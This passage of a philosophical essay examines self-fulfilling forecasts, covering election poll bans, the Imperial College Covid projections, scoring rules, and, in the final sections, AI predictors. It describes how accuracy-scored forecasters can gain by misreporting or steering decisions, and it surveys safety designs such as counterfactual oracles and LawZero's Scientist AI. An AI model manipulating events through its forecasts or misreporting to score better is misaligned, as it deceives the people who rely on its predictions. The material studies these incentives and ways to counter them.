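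Lammers and colleagues count this among the strongest evidence for a bandwagon effect. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is hard to believe. Each figure covers all the votes cast on a machine that day, including those cast before 7 p.m. If a quarter of the votes came later, about 47% of late voters would have had to switch to Bolsonaro to produce the run-off result. The affected places hadn't leaned right in 2014, but they may have differed in some other way that the adjustment missed.

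People in both countries learnt how most of the electorate had already voted, which is far stronger information than a poll taken a week beforehand. A more ordinary leak had a smaller effect in the 2017 French run-off between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, when foreign media released exit polls (surveys of people who have just voted) before French polling stations closed. *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout in the 2017 French Elections* (Grillo and Raiber, 2024) found that turnout after the release was 1.1 points lower than a comparison with the 2022 election would predict, and that the drop was larger near the Belgian border. It also found signs of a small underdog effect, which may have cut Macron's margin by up to a point. An earlier version of the paper had put the fall in turnout at 3 to 4 points, so the estimate depends heavily on the elections chosen for comparison.

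### Bans in France, Germany and India

In 1977, France banned publishing opinion polls in the week before each round of voting. In 2002, it shortened the ban to the day before and the day itself. Exit polls cannot be published until the last mainland polling stations close at 8 p.m. France separately moved the voting day in its western overseas territories. The overseas ministry explained to the Senate that knowing the mainland result probably raised abstention and could "possibly influence the sincerity of the voting choices". Germany forbids publishing exit polls while voting continues, with a fine of up to €50,000. Morton and colleagues cite a worldwide survey from 2003 in which 41 of the 59 countries that allowed exit polls had a similar rule.

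India's ban lasts longest, because its larger elections take place in phases over several weeks. Under an Act passed in 2009 and in force since February 2010, nobody may publish an exit poll until the last phase is over. In April 2026, the ban ran until 6:30 p.m. on the 29th, according to Ujiyari's *Beyond the Exit Poll* (2026), a guide for civil-service candidates. Officials feared that exit-poll results from early phases would sway people voting in later ones. *Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon?* (Chatterjee and Kamal, 2019) adds that political parties had complained of unscientific samples, and that a sting operation had caught polling agencies adjusting their predictions to suit clients.

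Chatterjee and Kamal then compared states that vote in phases with states that vote on one day, before and after the ban. The winner's share rose by about 3 points in state elections and 3.5 in national ones. If the ban caused the rise, exit polls had been helping the candidates who were behind, the opposite of what happened in Brazil. But the state estimate falls to less than a point without adjustments for factors such as population and literacy. It is also based on only four states, of which only Bihar voted in phases, so anything unusual about Bihar's election could have produced it.

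The French ban has a different weakness because it stops publication but not polling. Polling companies have early estimates by about 5 p.m. on election day, and they or their clients can pass these on. Belgian and Swiss media, which French law doesn't bind, have often published such figures, and in 2007 so many French readers visited their websites that several crashed. In 2017, Belgian outlets cited surveys by four unnamed pollsters while the French were still voting (Fortune, 2017). Before the 2022 run-off, France's eight main pollsters promised not to publish exit polls, and the official watchdog said that any figure appearing before 8 p.m. could only be a rumour. Strauss reported for Reuters that two Belgian outlets nevertheless put Macron on 55% to 58%, based on polls that ended at 5 p.m. He won with about 58.5%. According to La Prensa Latina's *Belgian daily*, one of the outlets said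 that French firms had carried out the surveys.

Under a ban of this kind, pollsters, their clients and readers of Belgian websites can still see new figures. During the two days of silence, a party can use a private poll to decide where to send its last volunteers, while voters must rely on polls published by Friday. If opinion shifts on Saturday, nobody may publish an updated figure, so voters are left with an out-of-date forecast.

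### Does silence leave things as they were?

Someone could accept all this evidence that forecasts move votes and still argue that a forecaster can stay neutral by publishing nothing. The voters would then produce whatever result they would have produced anyway, and the forecaster would have had no part in it. This is probably the best objection to the claim that no influential forecaster can be neutral, and the common moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it supports the objection.

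Philippa Foot defended the distinction between doing harm and letting it happen in a 1967 essay. She thought there was something wrong with most people for letting strangers abroad starve when they could have sent food, but sending them poisoned food would plainly be worse. James Rachels replied in 1975 with two cases. Smith drowns a young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones goes into the bathroom meaning to do the same, finds that the child has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels saw no moral difference between them and concluded that doing harm is not in itself worse than letting it happen.

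Rachels's cases show that an omission can be as bad as an act when the motive is equally bad and helping would require no sacrifice, but not that the distinction never matters. A pollster who publishes a figure that puts thousands of people off voting has intervened in their decisions, while one who publishes nothing has left those decisions to other influences and has a better answer to a losing candidate's complaint. But that answer is about blame, and a pollster who withholds a figure can be less to blame for an outcome and still have known that publishing would have changed it, as Jones knew that lifting the child out would have saved him.

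In 1993, Jeff McMahan discussed a boy who holds his finger in a leaking dike for hours and then goes home, after which the town floods. McMahan thought the boy lets the people drown but does not kill them, because the protection he withdraws was his own and depended on his staying. Someone who pulled the boy away would have killed them. A pollster who stops publishing is more like the boy, while a government that silences pollsters is more like the person who pulls him away, at least if the polls were doing some good.

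The boy's neighbours might have bought sandbags if they had known he would leave, and people come to rely on forecasters in a similar way. "What would have happened without a forecast" can therefore mean two things. One is what would happen in a country where this forecaster had never existed and people had formed their expectations from neighbours, rallies and other polls. The other is what would happen if a trusted forecaster who has published every Friday for years published nothing this Friday. The pollster can bring about only the second. By now voters have stopped looking elsewhere, rival pollsters may have closed, and everyone will wonder why the figure is missing. For a new forecaster with no audience, the two baselines are the same.

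### What people learn from a missing poll

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why it is hard to hide bad news by saying nothing. Grossman was writing about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the argument also applies to a political party with a private poll. Suppose voters think the poll is equally likely to put the party on 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 60%. The party wants voters to think it is as popular as possible. It can publish the result or keep quiet, but it can't lie.

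If voters inferred nothing from a party's silence, they would assume it had the average result, 50%. A party on 55% or 60% would therefore do better by publishing. Once voters realise this, they know that a silent party has one of the three lower results, and the same reasoning applies to those three.

| Results that silence could be hiding | What voters assume on average | Results the party would rather publish |
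|---|---|---|
| 40%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% | 50% | 55%, 60% |
| 40%, 45%, 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 40%, 45% | 42.5% | 45% |
| 40% | 40% | none |

In the end only a party on 40% keeps quiet, and voters can infer its exact poll result from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if voters know that the party has a poll, know which way the party would like to mislead them, and work out what its silence implies.

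Real voters only partly meet these conditions. Suppose half of all parties have no poll and can't prove it. A silent party may then have nothing to publish, and if parties on 40% and 45% keep quiet, voters who reason correctly will put a silent party on about 48%. A party on 50% still gains by publishing, but one on 40% can hide among those without polls. Voters do lower their estimate of silent parties by two points, which is unfair to those that have no poll to hide.

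A neutral pollster doesn't want any party to look popular, so it doesn't face the same pressure to publish. But voters can still learn from its silence if that silence depends on what the poll found. Suppose a pollster has read Westwood and colleagues and decides to protect turnout by publishing forecasts of close races and withholding forecasts of one-sided ones. Once voters notice the pattern, they can infer from a missing forecast that the race is one-sided. They may well know from other sources who is ahead, and those inclined to stay at home in such a race will do so. The policy works only while voters are unaware of it, so the pollster has to keep it secret from the people whose votes it affects.

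The same is true of an adviser who withholds only alarming forecasts. Each silence may seem harmless, but the public learns from the pattern that silence means an alarming forecast. The adviser then has to publish in quiet times to avoid causing a panic, and has no harmless option when the news is bad.

### A rule of silence fixed in advance

A forecaster's silence reveals nothing about the race if the forecaster decides when to be silent before seeing any figures. French voters who find no new poll in their newspaper on the Saturday before an election learn nothing from its absence, because the law bans publication whatever the polls found. The ban has to be a law that binds everyone. If silence were voluntary, a party with a good poll would publish it, and voters would draw conclusions about the parties that published nothing. The leaks from Belgium weaken the French ban for the same reason.

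Much of the objection therefore stands. A pollster who follows a general rule of silence, adopted without knowing whom it would help, is neutral in aim. If the rule has stood long enough for people to form their expectations in other ways, it may also leave each candidate about as likely to win as if the pollster had never existed. This is one of the two senses of neutrality of effect, and a forecaster who publishes can achieve it only by chance.

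A ban cannot achieve the other sense of neutrality of effect, helping and hindering all sides equally. It helps whoever is behind where polls create bandwagons, and whoever is ahead where polls create sympathy for underdogs, as they may have done in India. Legislators who know which effect polls have in their country, and which party usually leads, can favour a party by passing a ban that doesn't mention any. They would be like the newspaper editor who chose the forecast by choosing the rule, and legislators usually know whom a ban would help.

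Withholding polls also harms voters. In a race with three candidates, people who mainly want to keep one of them out need to know which of the other two has a better chance. Without a published poll they have to guess, and some will waste their votes on the weaker one. The parties will still have their own polls and will readily tell voters whom to support.

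## Epidemic projections, ranges and conditional forecasts

A forecaster who has to publish something can still hope to stay neutral by hedging, either by giving a range or a probability instead of a definite prediction, or by stating only what will happen if somebody takes a certain action. Epidemiologists often hedged in these ways during the Covid-19 pandemic, but their best-known report still helped to change what a government did.

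### What Imperial College projected

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), with estimates of how Covid-19 would spread through Great Britain and the United States. The team simulated a population of individuals who infected one another at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, a number called R0, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They then simulated the epidemic under different policies.

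| Policy in Great Britain | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 410,000 to 550,000 |
| Three months of isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s | about 250,000 |
| Isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone, switched on and off over two years | 44,000 to 120,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities closed as well | 5,600 to 48,000 |

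With an R0 of 2.4, the first row gives 510,000 deaths, and the figure for the United States was 2.2 million. Ferguson and colleagues made these numbers conditional on "the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The second policy would halve the deaths but still require at least eight times the available hospital beds. The last two would keep the epidemic small, but people would have to keep their distance most of the time until a vaccine arrived.

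Epidemiologists call an if-then statement of this kind a projection. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* contrasts it with a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen. Ferguson and colleagues used both "predict" and "projections", but the word "unlikely" shows that they weren't forecasting 510,000 deaths.

Even the width of the range was a choice, because the range in the first row reflects only uncertainty about R0. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die, with an interval from 0.4% to 1.4%. Deaths rise in proportion to that share, so including that interval would have given a range of roughly 230,000 to 790,000 around the estimate of 510,000.

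They also went beyond projecting. They concluded that suppression, meaning measures strict enough to make the epidemic shrink, was "the only viable strategy at the current time", even though they wrote that they weren't considering the ethical or economic implications of either strategy. A strategy is viable only by some standard, and theirs was that patients must not overwhelm the hospitals. The simulation didn't produce that standard, though most people in Britain would probably have accepted it.

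### How the report may have changed the epidemic

White's *How models change the world* describes a "sudden about face" by the British government in the days after the report's publication. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) traces the report's influence through scientific advisers, ministers and the public.

Their account of the advisers draws on work by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The government's emergency advisory group began by listing measures without telling ministers which aim to pursue. By 9 March it was recommending that they slow the epidemic with some combination of measures. It first discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it called for schools to close immediately. Birch suggests that one graph may have mattered a great deal. It showed that patients would need more critical care beds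 than were available, and some of the advisers may not have realised before how large the gap was.

Ministers adopted almost all the recommended measures within days, but the timing doesn't prove that the report was the cause. Ferguson and colleagues explain that they had reached their conclusion only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimated need for intensive care. Ministers might have acted on that news without any simulation. Van Basshuysen and colleagues admit that the effect on the public is even more speculative. People in many places cut their contacts before they were ordered to, but they may have been reacting to the spread of the disease rather than to projections of it.

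Some critics called the projections too pessimistic because they exceeded the deaths that occurred. This criticism is mistaken if it compares an epidemic under lockdown with a projection for no measures. The philosopher Eric Winsberg makes a better criticism. He argues that the Imperial model and closely related models were too pessimistic even for places with mild measures, such as Sweden and Florida. Defenders can reply that the projections assumed no spontaneous changes in behaviour, a condition no real country met. Winsberg calls this "extremely convenient", with some justification, because nobody can refute a projection whose condition never holds.

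Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that people assessing a model afterwards should count its good effects as well as its accuracy. They compare the modellers to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he changes his habits. If the patient reforms and lives, nobody thinks worse of the doctor. But they reject building or choosing a model for the effects it will have, and write that "there should be no wishful modelling".

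Winsberg replies that modellers deserve no praise for "doomsday predictions" that push people into the behaviour the modellers favour. Staying at home has drawbacks, and the public needs an accurate model to judge whether the benefits outweigh them. If the modellers assumed the best course of action when they built the model, using it to make that judgement is circular. Winsberg seems right about deliberate exaggeration, which van Basshuysen and colleagues don't defend either.

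Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, finds a gap in the rule of judging effects only afterwards. Modellers who expect their work to change people's behaviour can't stop expecting it, and pretending that they don't expect it also misleads the public. Publishing nothing would also have changed the pandemic. Ortmann discusses a test of neutrality of aim proposed by Donal Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors, under which modellers should make only the choices they would still make if they changed their minds about which outcome was desirable. Ortmann objects that putting accuracy ahead of consequences is itself a value judgement. That is true, but the test can still be useful because modellers can announce this judgement in advance and apply it whichever side it helps.

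### Can a scientist report only the probability?

Philosophers debated whether hedging can keep values out of science long before Covid. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

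Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same batch could go to children or to animals, and a mistake would matter far more if it went to children. The scientist can't know every use in advance, so no single standard of evidence for accepting the hypothesis would suit them all, but everyone can use a probability.

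Rudner foresaw this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted that 90% is the right figure and has decided to stop checking it. A follower of Jeffrey can say that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. That may be true of the scientist's state of mind, but someone still has to choose when to publish and what number to print.

Gregor Betz offered a different defence in 2013. He argued that a scientist who isn't sure of a probability can weaken the claim by giving a range of probabilities, stating what is merely possible, or saying what follows from certain assumptions. With enough hedging, the claim becomes as safe as everyday facts that nobody doubts, and the scientist no longer has to weigh the consequences of being wrong. But a claim hedged this much may not help anyone decide what to do.

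Rudner, Jeffrey and Betz were all concerned with error. Rudner's argument wouldn't apply to a scientist with perfect knowledge, who would have no risk of a mistake to weigh. But the newspaper that can truthfully announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run has to choose a figure even if its editors know exactly how the chance of a run depends on what they print. They can't follow Jeffrey and just report the probability, because each figure becomes the probability only when they print it.

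Betz's advice would keep the newspaper truthful, but its forecast would still affect the chance of a run. In that example, the actual chance is between about 8% and 95%, whatever single figure readers take from the paper. The editors could print that range and be sure of being right, but readers would still react to it. With no announcement, the chance of a run would be 20%. It would rise to about 49% if readers treated the middle of the range as the forecast, and to about 93% if they treated the upper end that way. Editors who pick the ends of the range, instead of computing them by a fixed rule, can also push readers one way or the other without printing anything false.

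### When no number comes true

A forecaster can also face the opposite problem, in which every possible figure is wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show this with a very simple model of a Covid epidemic that ends in either many cases or few. Let F be the announced probability of many cases. If F is more than one half, officials impose social distancing, and few cases always follow. Otherwise they don't impose it, and many cases always follow.

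If the forecast is 80%, officials bring in distancing, and the actual probability of many cases is zero. If it is 30%, or exactly 50%, they do nothing, and many cases are certain. In the square used for the theorem of 1954, the response line runs along the top as far as the middle, then drops straight to the bottom. It jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so no forecast is self-consistent.

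The result depends on the sudden jump. Suppose instead that the officials respond gradually, imposing distancing with probability F. Then R(F) = 1 − F, and solving F = 1 − F gives 50% as the only self-consistent forecast. It comes true only because it makes the officials as likely as not to act, so it gives them little help in deciding. It is also neither stable nor unstable, since a forecaster who starts at 30% and keeps revising alternates between 30% and 70% forever.

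Real officials probably fall between these two cases. If the probability of distancing rises from zero to one as the forecast goes from 45% to 55%, a forecast of 50% is still self-consistent, but announcing 51% would reduce the actual probability to 40%. The forecaster has less room for error when officials respond more decisively around a threshold.

Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem with a conditional forecast, which gives a separate figure for each action. In their example, the probability of many cases is 100% without distancing and zero with it. Officials who want few cases read both figures and impose distancing. Both figures remain correct after publication, because the forecast affects which action the officials take but not what each action does.

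This is guaranteed to work only if the forecast influences the outcome solely through the stated action, and no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. Under those conditions there is only one correct set of figures, so the forecaster can't choose among them. A model trained to give such forecasts also needn't change when its developer retrains it on data it helped to produce. But Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast can also affect the outcome by another path, a correct forecast may not exist.

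They also mention a simpler remedy that some Covid forecasters used, which was to forecast only a short time ahead, before new policies would have much effect on the figures. Such forecasts help a hospital plan its staffing, but not a minister who has to choose the policy. The remedy wouldn't help with a bank run either, because depositors can react within hours.

### Why a dishonest forecast can score better

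A forecaster may not give the correct answer even when there is only one. Officials can reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest forecaster expects the best score. But the usual rules were designed for events that the forecast can't influence, and Boeken and colleagues show that these rules can fail even when conditional forecasts work as intended.

They adapt an example from earlier work, restated here with two plans for stopping an outbreak. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and Plan B has 25%. Officials adopt whichever plan the forecaster rates higher, then score the forecast for that plan by its squared error, where lower is better. An honest forecaster gives the true figures, the officials choose Plan A, and the average error is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster says Plan A has only a 20% chance but gives the true figure for Plan B, so the officials choose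 Plan B and the average error is about 0.19.

So the liar gets a better score, because Plan B usually fails and is therefore easier to predict. Nobody tries Plan A, so nobody discovers the lie, and the outbreak is half as likely to end. The 25% forecast for Plan B will look sound however often officials check it. A forecaster may also lie about the action officials do take. Boeken and colleagues prove that no scoring rule of the usual kind can guarantee honesty even about that action when the officials' method of choosing is unknown.

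One of their solutions is to pay the forecaster mainly for the result that the officials want, with a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose the forecaster earns one point if the outbreak stops and up to a fifth of a point for accuracy. An honest forecast then earns about 0.65 points on average, and the lie about 0.41. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between the plans, so the officials need some idea of that difference beforehand. This payment rule makes the forecaster honest by giving them a stake in the outcome, so it gives up neutrality of aim. That hardly matters if everyone wants the outbreak to stop, but if people disagree about what they want, the forecaster is paid to advance the aims of whoever wrote the rule.

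The other solution keeps accuracy as the only goal, but subtracts the part of the error that comes from the event being hard to predict. The average squared error is (p − f)² + p(1 − p), where p is the true probability and f is the forecast. A forecaster can lower the second term by steering officials towards a more predictable plan, so the officials estimate that term from the results and remove it. In the example, honesty and the lie then score equally well. The forecaster no longer gains by lying, but still isn't penalized for it, because the lie concerned a plan that nobody tried. To penalize it, officials would have to try each plan some of the time. They also need at least two results for every plan they score, which is easy for a hospital with thousands of patients but not for a country in its first epidemic of a new disease.

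### What the forecaster still decides

A conditional forecast covers only the options somebody chose to include. Ferguson and colleagues considered five measures, which give 32 combinations if each is either on or off, before varying the dates. Their main results for slowing the epidemic cover seven combinations, and those for suppressing it cover three. They mentioned testing and contact tracing on the South Korean model as a possibility for later, when case numbers had fallen, but gave no death figures for it. Nobody can list every option, and leaving out a hopeless one does no harm, but a minister choosing from the list is limited to what is on it. A forecaster who knows what ministers fear can often guess which listed option they will take.

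The forecaster also decides which outcomes to report. The Imperial figures covered deaths and hospital beds. Van Basshuysen and colleagues worry that such figures make economic, social and psychological harms less noticeable, and may lead to worse decisions overall. If a second table had estimated lost schooling and income, ministers might have made the same decision, but they would have had to make the trade-off openly. The choice of outcomes needn't show that the modellers were biased, because deaths were easier to project than loneliness.

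Several teams working independently could reduce this discretion, since one team may list what another left out. Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that influence over events is a problem mainly when it is concentrated, meaning that some research carries more weight than its quality deserves. The example is a 2010 paper by economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90% of national income to shrinking economies. Governments cited it to justify spending cuts, and other economists published similar findings, before a graduate student and two colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in 2013. So extra teams help only if they check one another's work and ask different questions, and there was little time for either in March 2020.

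### Millions of readers and nobody to decide

A forecast of what will happen if the government orders distancing depends on how millions of people respond to the order. According to van Basshuysen and colleagues, the effectiveness of distancing was one of the three assumptions to which the Imperial model was most sensitive. That effectiveness depends partly on how frightened people are, and the projection itself may frighten them. If it does, the forecast affects the outcome even when the government's decision is held fixed, and there is no longer a guarantee of one correct answer.

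A higher projected death toll may make people more careful, much as a forecast of a traffic jam keeps drivers off the road. The forecaster must then look again for a self-consistent figure, this time for a single policy. There may be several such figures if people follow the rules only when they expect their neighbours to. A forecast that most people will comply and few will die could then be correct if announced, and so could a forecast that most will give up and many will die.

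The doctor's warning works well because the patient alone decides whether to stop smoking. Ortmann contrasts it with an economist's warning that a bank will face a run if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. No customer can decide whether 10% will withdraw. Each wants to know how many others will, but the economist has made that number a condition of the forecast instead of predicting it. Ortmann adds that repeated warnings may make customers so nervous that withdrawals by 5% would start the run. The bank's cash would last as long as before, but fewer early withdrawals might set off the rest.

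A forecaster can sometimes make a forecast conditional on someone's decision. A central bank could ask for the chance of a run if it lends to the bank and the chance if it doesn't, much as ministers could ask about distancing, and use the two figures to decide whether to lend. But if the forecaster publishes both figures, depositors will read them too, and will withdraw or stay depending on what they expect the central bank to do. And if the central bank decides not to lend, there may again be three correct forecasts of a run, and the condition doesn't determine which one to publish.

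## AI predictors designed to have nothing to choose

The newspaper in the bank-run example relied on an AI for its forecast, which is now plausible. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses, reports that a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. That is about the top 3%, up from the top 6% for similar bots in summer 2025 and the top 5% that autumn. On another test, ForecastBench, AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with unusually good long-run records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

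Readers have good reason to act on forecasts this good, and to expect others to do the same. Only a forecaster with that kind of influence can have several different announcements available that would each come true if made. Some researchers have therefore tried to design an AI that forecasts well but never has to choose among correct answers.

### What a score for accuracy rewards

Scoring an AI on accuracy can reward more than accurate forecasts, because a forecast that influences events can also earn a better score by making them easier to predict. This can happen even when only one announcement would match the chance it produces. Suppose that announcing 70% gives an event a 70% chance of happening, and that each point added to the announcement adds a quarter of a point to the real chance. Announcing 70% then has an average squared error of 0.21. Announcing 80% raises the real chance to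 72.5%, so the forecast is off by 7.5 points. Yet the average squared error falls to 0.205, because an event with a 72.5% chance is easier to predict than one with a 70% chance.

The penalty for a small exaggeration grows with its square, while the gain in predictability grows in direct proportion to it. A small enough exaggeration therefore improves the expected score, unless the announcement has no effect at that point or extra confidence brings no gain there, as at exactly 50% under squared error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem by constructing, for each rule, a response function whose only self-consistent forecast scores worse than some other report. They also show that for a smooth response function chosen at random from a broad enough range, the best-scoring report is almost surely not self-consistent, except possibly at 0% or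 100%.

To see how large the errors might be, they simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes with 1,000 random response functions, 948 of which gave a result in time. On average, the best-scoring report was 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent ones. For comparison, certainty about one outcome is 1.41 from certainty about another. These were toy cases with straight-line responses, so they only roughly indicate what a real predictor would do.

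A better scoring rule helps a little. For events with two outcomes, some rules bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to self-consistency. But such a rule must make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on it might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. The rule would also still favour either the highest or the lowest of several self-consistent forecasts. For events with more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to self-consistency.

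An AI trained only on old records can't influence them, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes several ways it could still come to steer events through its forecasts. The AI might search for whichever answer it expects to score best. Companies might keep the models with the best records, whatever the reason for those records. Or habits formed on historical data might carry over to a setting where the AI's forecasts do influence events.

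Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring prediction for these patients is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care. Nine in ten of them die, and the average squared error is 0.13. A prediction of 71% would trigger the extra care and most of them would survive, but the average squared error would be 0.42.

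### Setting predictors against each other

The hospital could ask for two conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without. But a predictor could then gain by making extra care look useless, just as the dishonest forecaster gained by disparaging the better plan for stopping an outbreak.

Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If one predictor steers the doctors towards a more predictable treatment, the others' forecasts become easier too, so it gains no advantage. Suppose two predictors both forecast that 95% of these patients will die with extra care. They make the same error, so each scores zero. One of them can do better by forecasting the true figure of 20%. Under Hudson's rule, the doctors judge each treatment by its most hopeful forecast, so they provide the extra care, and the predictor that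 forecast 20% beats the other by about 0.56. A predictor that made a bad treatment look good would lose in the same way to one that forecast its results accurately.

Hudson proves that once no predictor can gain by changing its own report, the doctors choose the treatment they would choose if they knew the true risks. The main proof assumes every predictor knows those risks, and it guarantees honest reports only about the treatment the doctors choose, while constraining reports about the others less tightly. In small experiments, training on this rule made forecasts more accurate and decisions better, and it could remove manipulative behavior a model had already learned.

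This is probably the best answer to the scoring problem when the forecast affects events only through a decision somebody has to make. Bank depositors don't fit this description. Even with perfectly honest predictors, there would still be three correct forecasts for the bank.

### A correct forecast can be a disaster

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a case where honesty leads to the worst possible result. A donor has written your charity a cheque for £1 million and is willing to give anything up to £2 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks you to predict the gift, then writes a new cheque for one pound less than you predicted. The only correct prediction is £0. If the donor instead adds a pound, up to the limit, the only correct prediction is £2 million.

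In the square used for the 1954 theorem, the mean donor's response line runs one pound below the diagonal until it reaches the bottom, so the two lines can meet only at the corner, where the gift is zero. If the donor could also impose fines, the only correct prediction would be the largest possible fine. The original £1 million makes no difference. A correct forecast can therefore be of the worst possible outcome, however good the outcome would have been without a forecast.

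Armstrong concedes that real donors don't behave like this, and that most self-fulfilling forecasts concern events that were already finely balanced. A more realistic danger is a forecast that changes what people attempt. The owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit, and the AI answers zero. The owner assumes that the AI foresees a disaster and closes the company, so its profit is zero, as forecast. A forecast of £10 million might instead persuade the owner to stake everything on the one project that could earn that much.

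### Forecasting what happens if nobody reads the forecast

Researchers in this field call an AI that only answers questions an oracle. Armstrong and a co-author, O'Rorke, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. The oracle writes down a forecast.
2. A random device erases some of the forecasts, say one in ten, before anybody can read them.
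3. When the device erases a forecast, the developers wait for the outcome and score the erased forecast against it.
4. When the device lets a forecast through, people read it and act on it, but the developers don't score it.

The oracle is scored only on forecasts that nobody has read, so their content can't have influenced the outcome, and the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. Its only correct answer is the no-announcement baseline, which is £1 million for the donor and 20% for the bank. Because the device erases forecasts at random, readers learn nothing about the news from a missing forecast.

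Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, although a person who asks a question intends to read the answer. In the bank example, if the oracle publishes 20% and depositors treat it as an ordinary forecast, the actual chance of a run becomes about 16%. The error here is small and in a welcome direction, but neither is guaranteed. If the oracle forecast a £1 million gift and you told the donor that figure, the forecast would be wrong by only a pound, but a donor who halved every prediction would give you £500,000.

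The objection is right about what most people want from a forecast, but the counterfactual answer is still useful. A central bank deciding whether to let anyone publish a forecast would want to know what would happen without one. The answer also works well as an ordinary forecast where readers have little effect on events. A bigger practical drawback is that the developers have to erase some real forecasts before anyone reads them, and train the predictor only on those occasions. A hospital could do this with one patient in ten, if it could justify withholding the information. For elections or panics, the developers might wait decades for enough erased forecasts.

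### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI that is meant to have no preferences about what happens. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare it to an ideal scientist who wants to understand the world, not change it. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability of statements from a fixed body of data. The developers never reward a version of the Predictor for the effects of its published answers, and they don't choose between versions by how well their forecasts turned out after release. The work is still under way, so what follows describes a design.

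*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how its proposed Predictor would handle forecasts that influence events. The Predictor treats its own published answer as an intervention, a value that somebody else sets. An operator can ask how likely a bank run would be if the published answer were 10%, then 11%, and so on. Each question specifies the announcement, so it has only one correct reply. Together the replies give the response function, which shows how the probability of a run depends on the published answer.

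The Predictor doesn't decide which answer to publish. A separate component, the Scaffold, does that with program code that people can inspect. For the bank, it looks for a figure q that satisfies

q = Q(run, if the published answer is q)

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. This is the condition for a self-consistent forecast, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true response function. Bengio and colleagues note that several figures may satisfy it, or none. If none does, the Scaffold can publish the figure that comes closest. If several do, it has to choose by "explicit, audited criteria", and they give examples of criteria they would accept:

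- how well the Predictor meets its training objective
- how well calibrated it is on the data it learned from
- how closely an answer satisfies the consistency condition
- results on fixed sets of test questions
- the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so that the Scaffold can prefer the answer less likely to lead to it

Most of these criteria don't distinguish between 10%, 60% and 90%. All three figures satisfy the condition exactly, and the Predictor's record on old data is the same whichever one the Scaffold publishes. Only the estimates of harm differ, so if the designers have listed a bank run as a harm, the Scaffold publishes 10%.

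That choice gives up neutrality of aim, but does so openly, in code that an auditor can read. Bengio and colleagues accept that people must decide what counts as harm. If an election had two self-fulfilling forecasts, the designers would have to specify whose victory counted as the harm, or the Scaffold would have no way to choose between them.

Four months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested in a footnote that the system could choose without regard to consequences, for example by picking the prediction that commits least about the future. They don't define this, but for a single probability it would naturally mean the figure closest to 50%. For the bank, that figure is 60%, which is also the unstable forecast. Both rules are explicit and an auditor could check either of them, but this rule triples the baseline chance of a run, while the other halves it.

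The design also includes a Guardrail, which withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the odds of a listed harm by more than a set amount, compared with publishing nothing. This treats silence as the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs separate analysis when withholding an answer carries its own risk, which could often be the case for an oracle that people consult every day.

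### Heitzig's oracle that reports a set

People ask for forecasts in order to act on them, so Heitzig doesn't try to stop forecasts from influencing people. Heitzig worries that any freedom an AI predictor has to pick among correct answers is "a lever it could learn to pull", and therefore proposes a set-valued forecast, with a rule that determines exactly which set to report.

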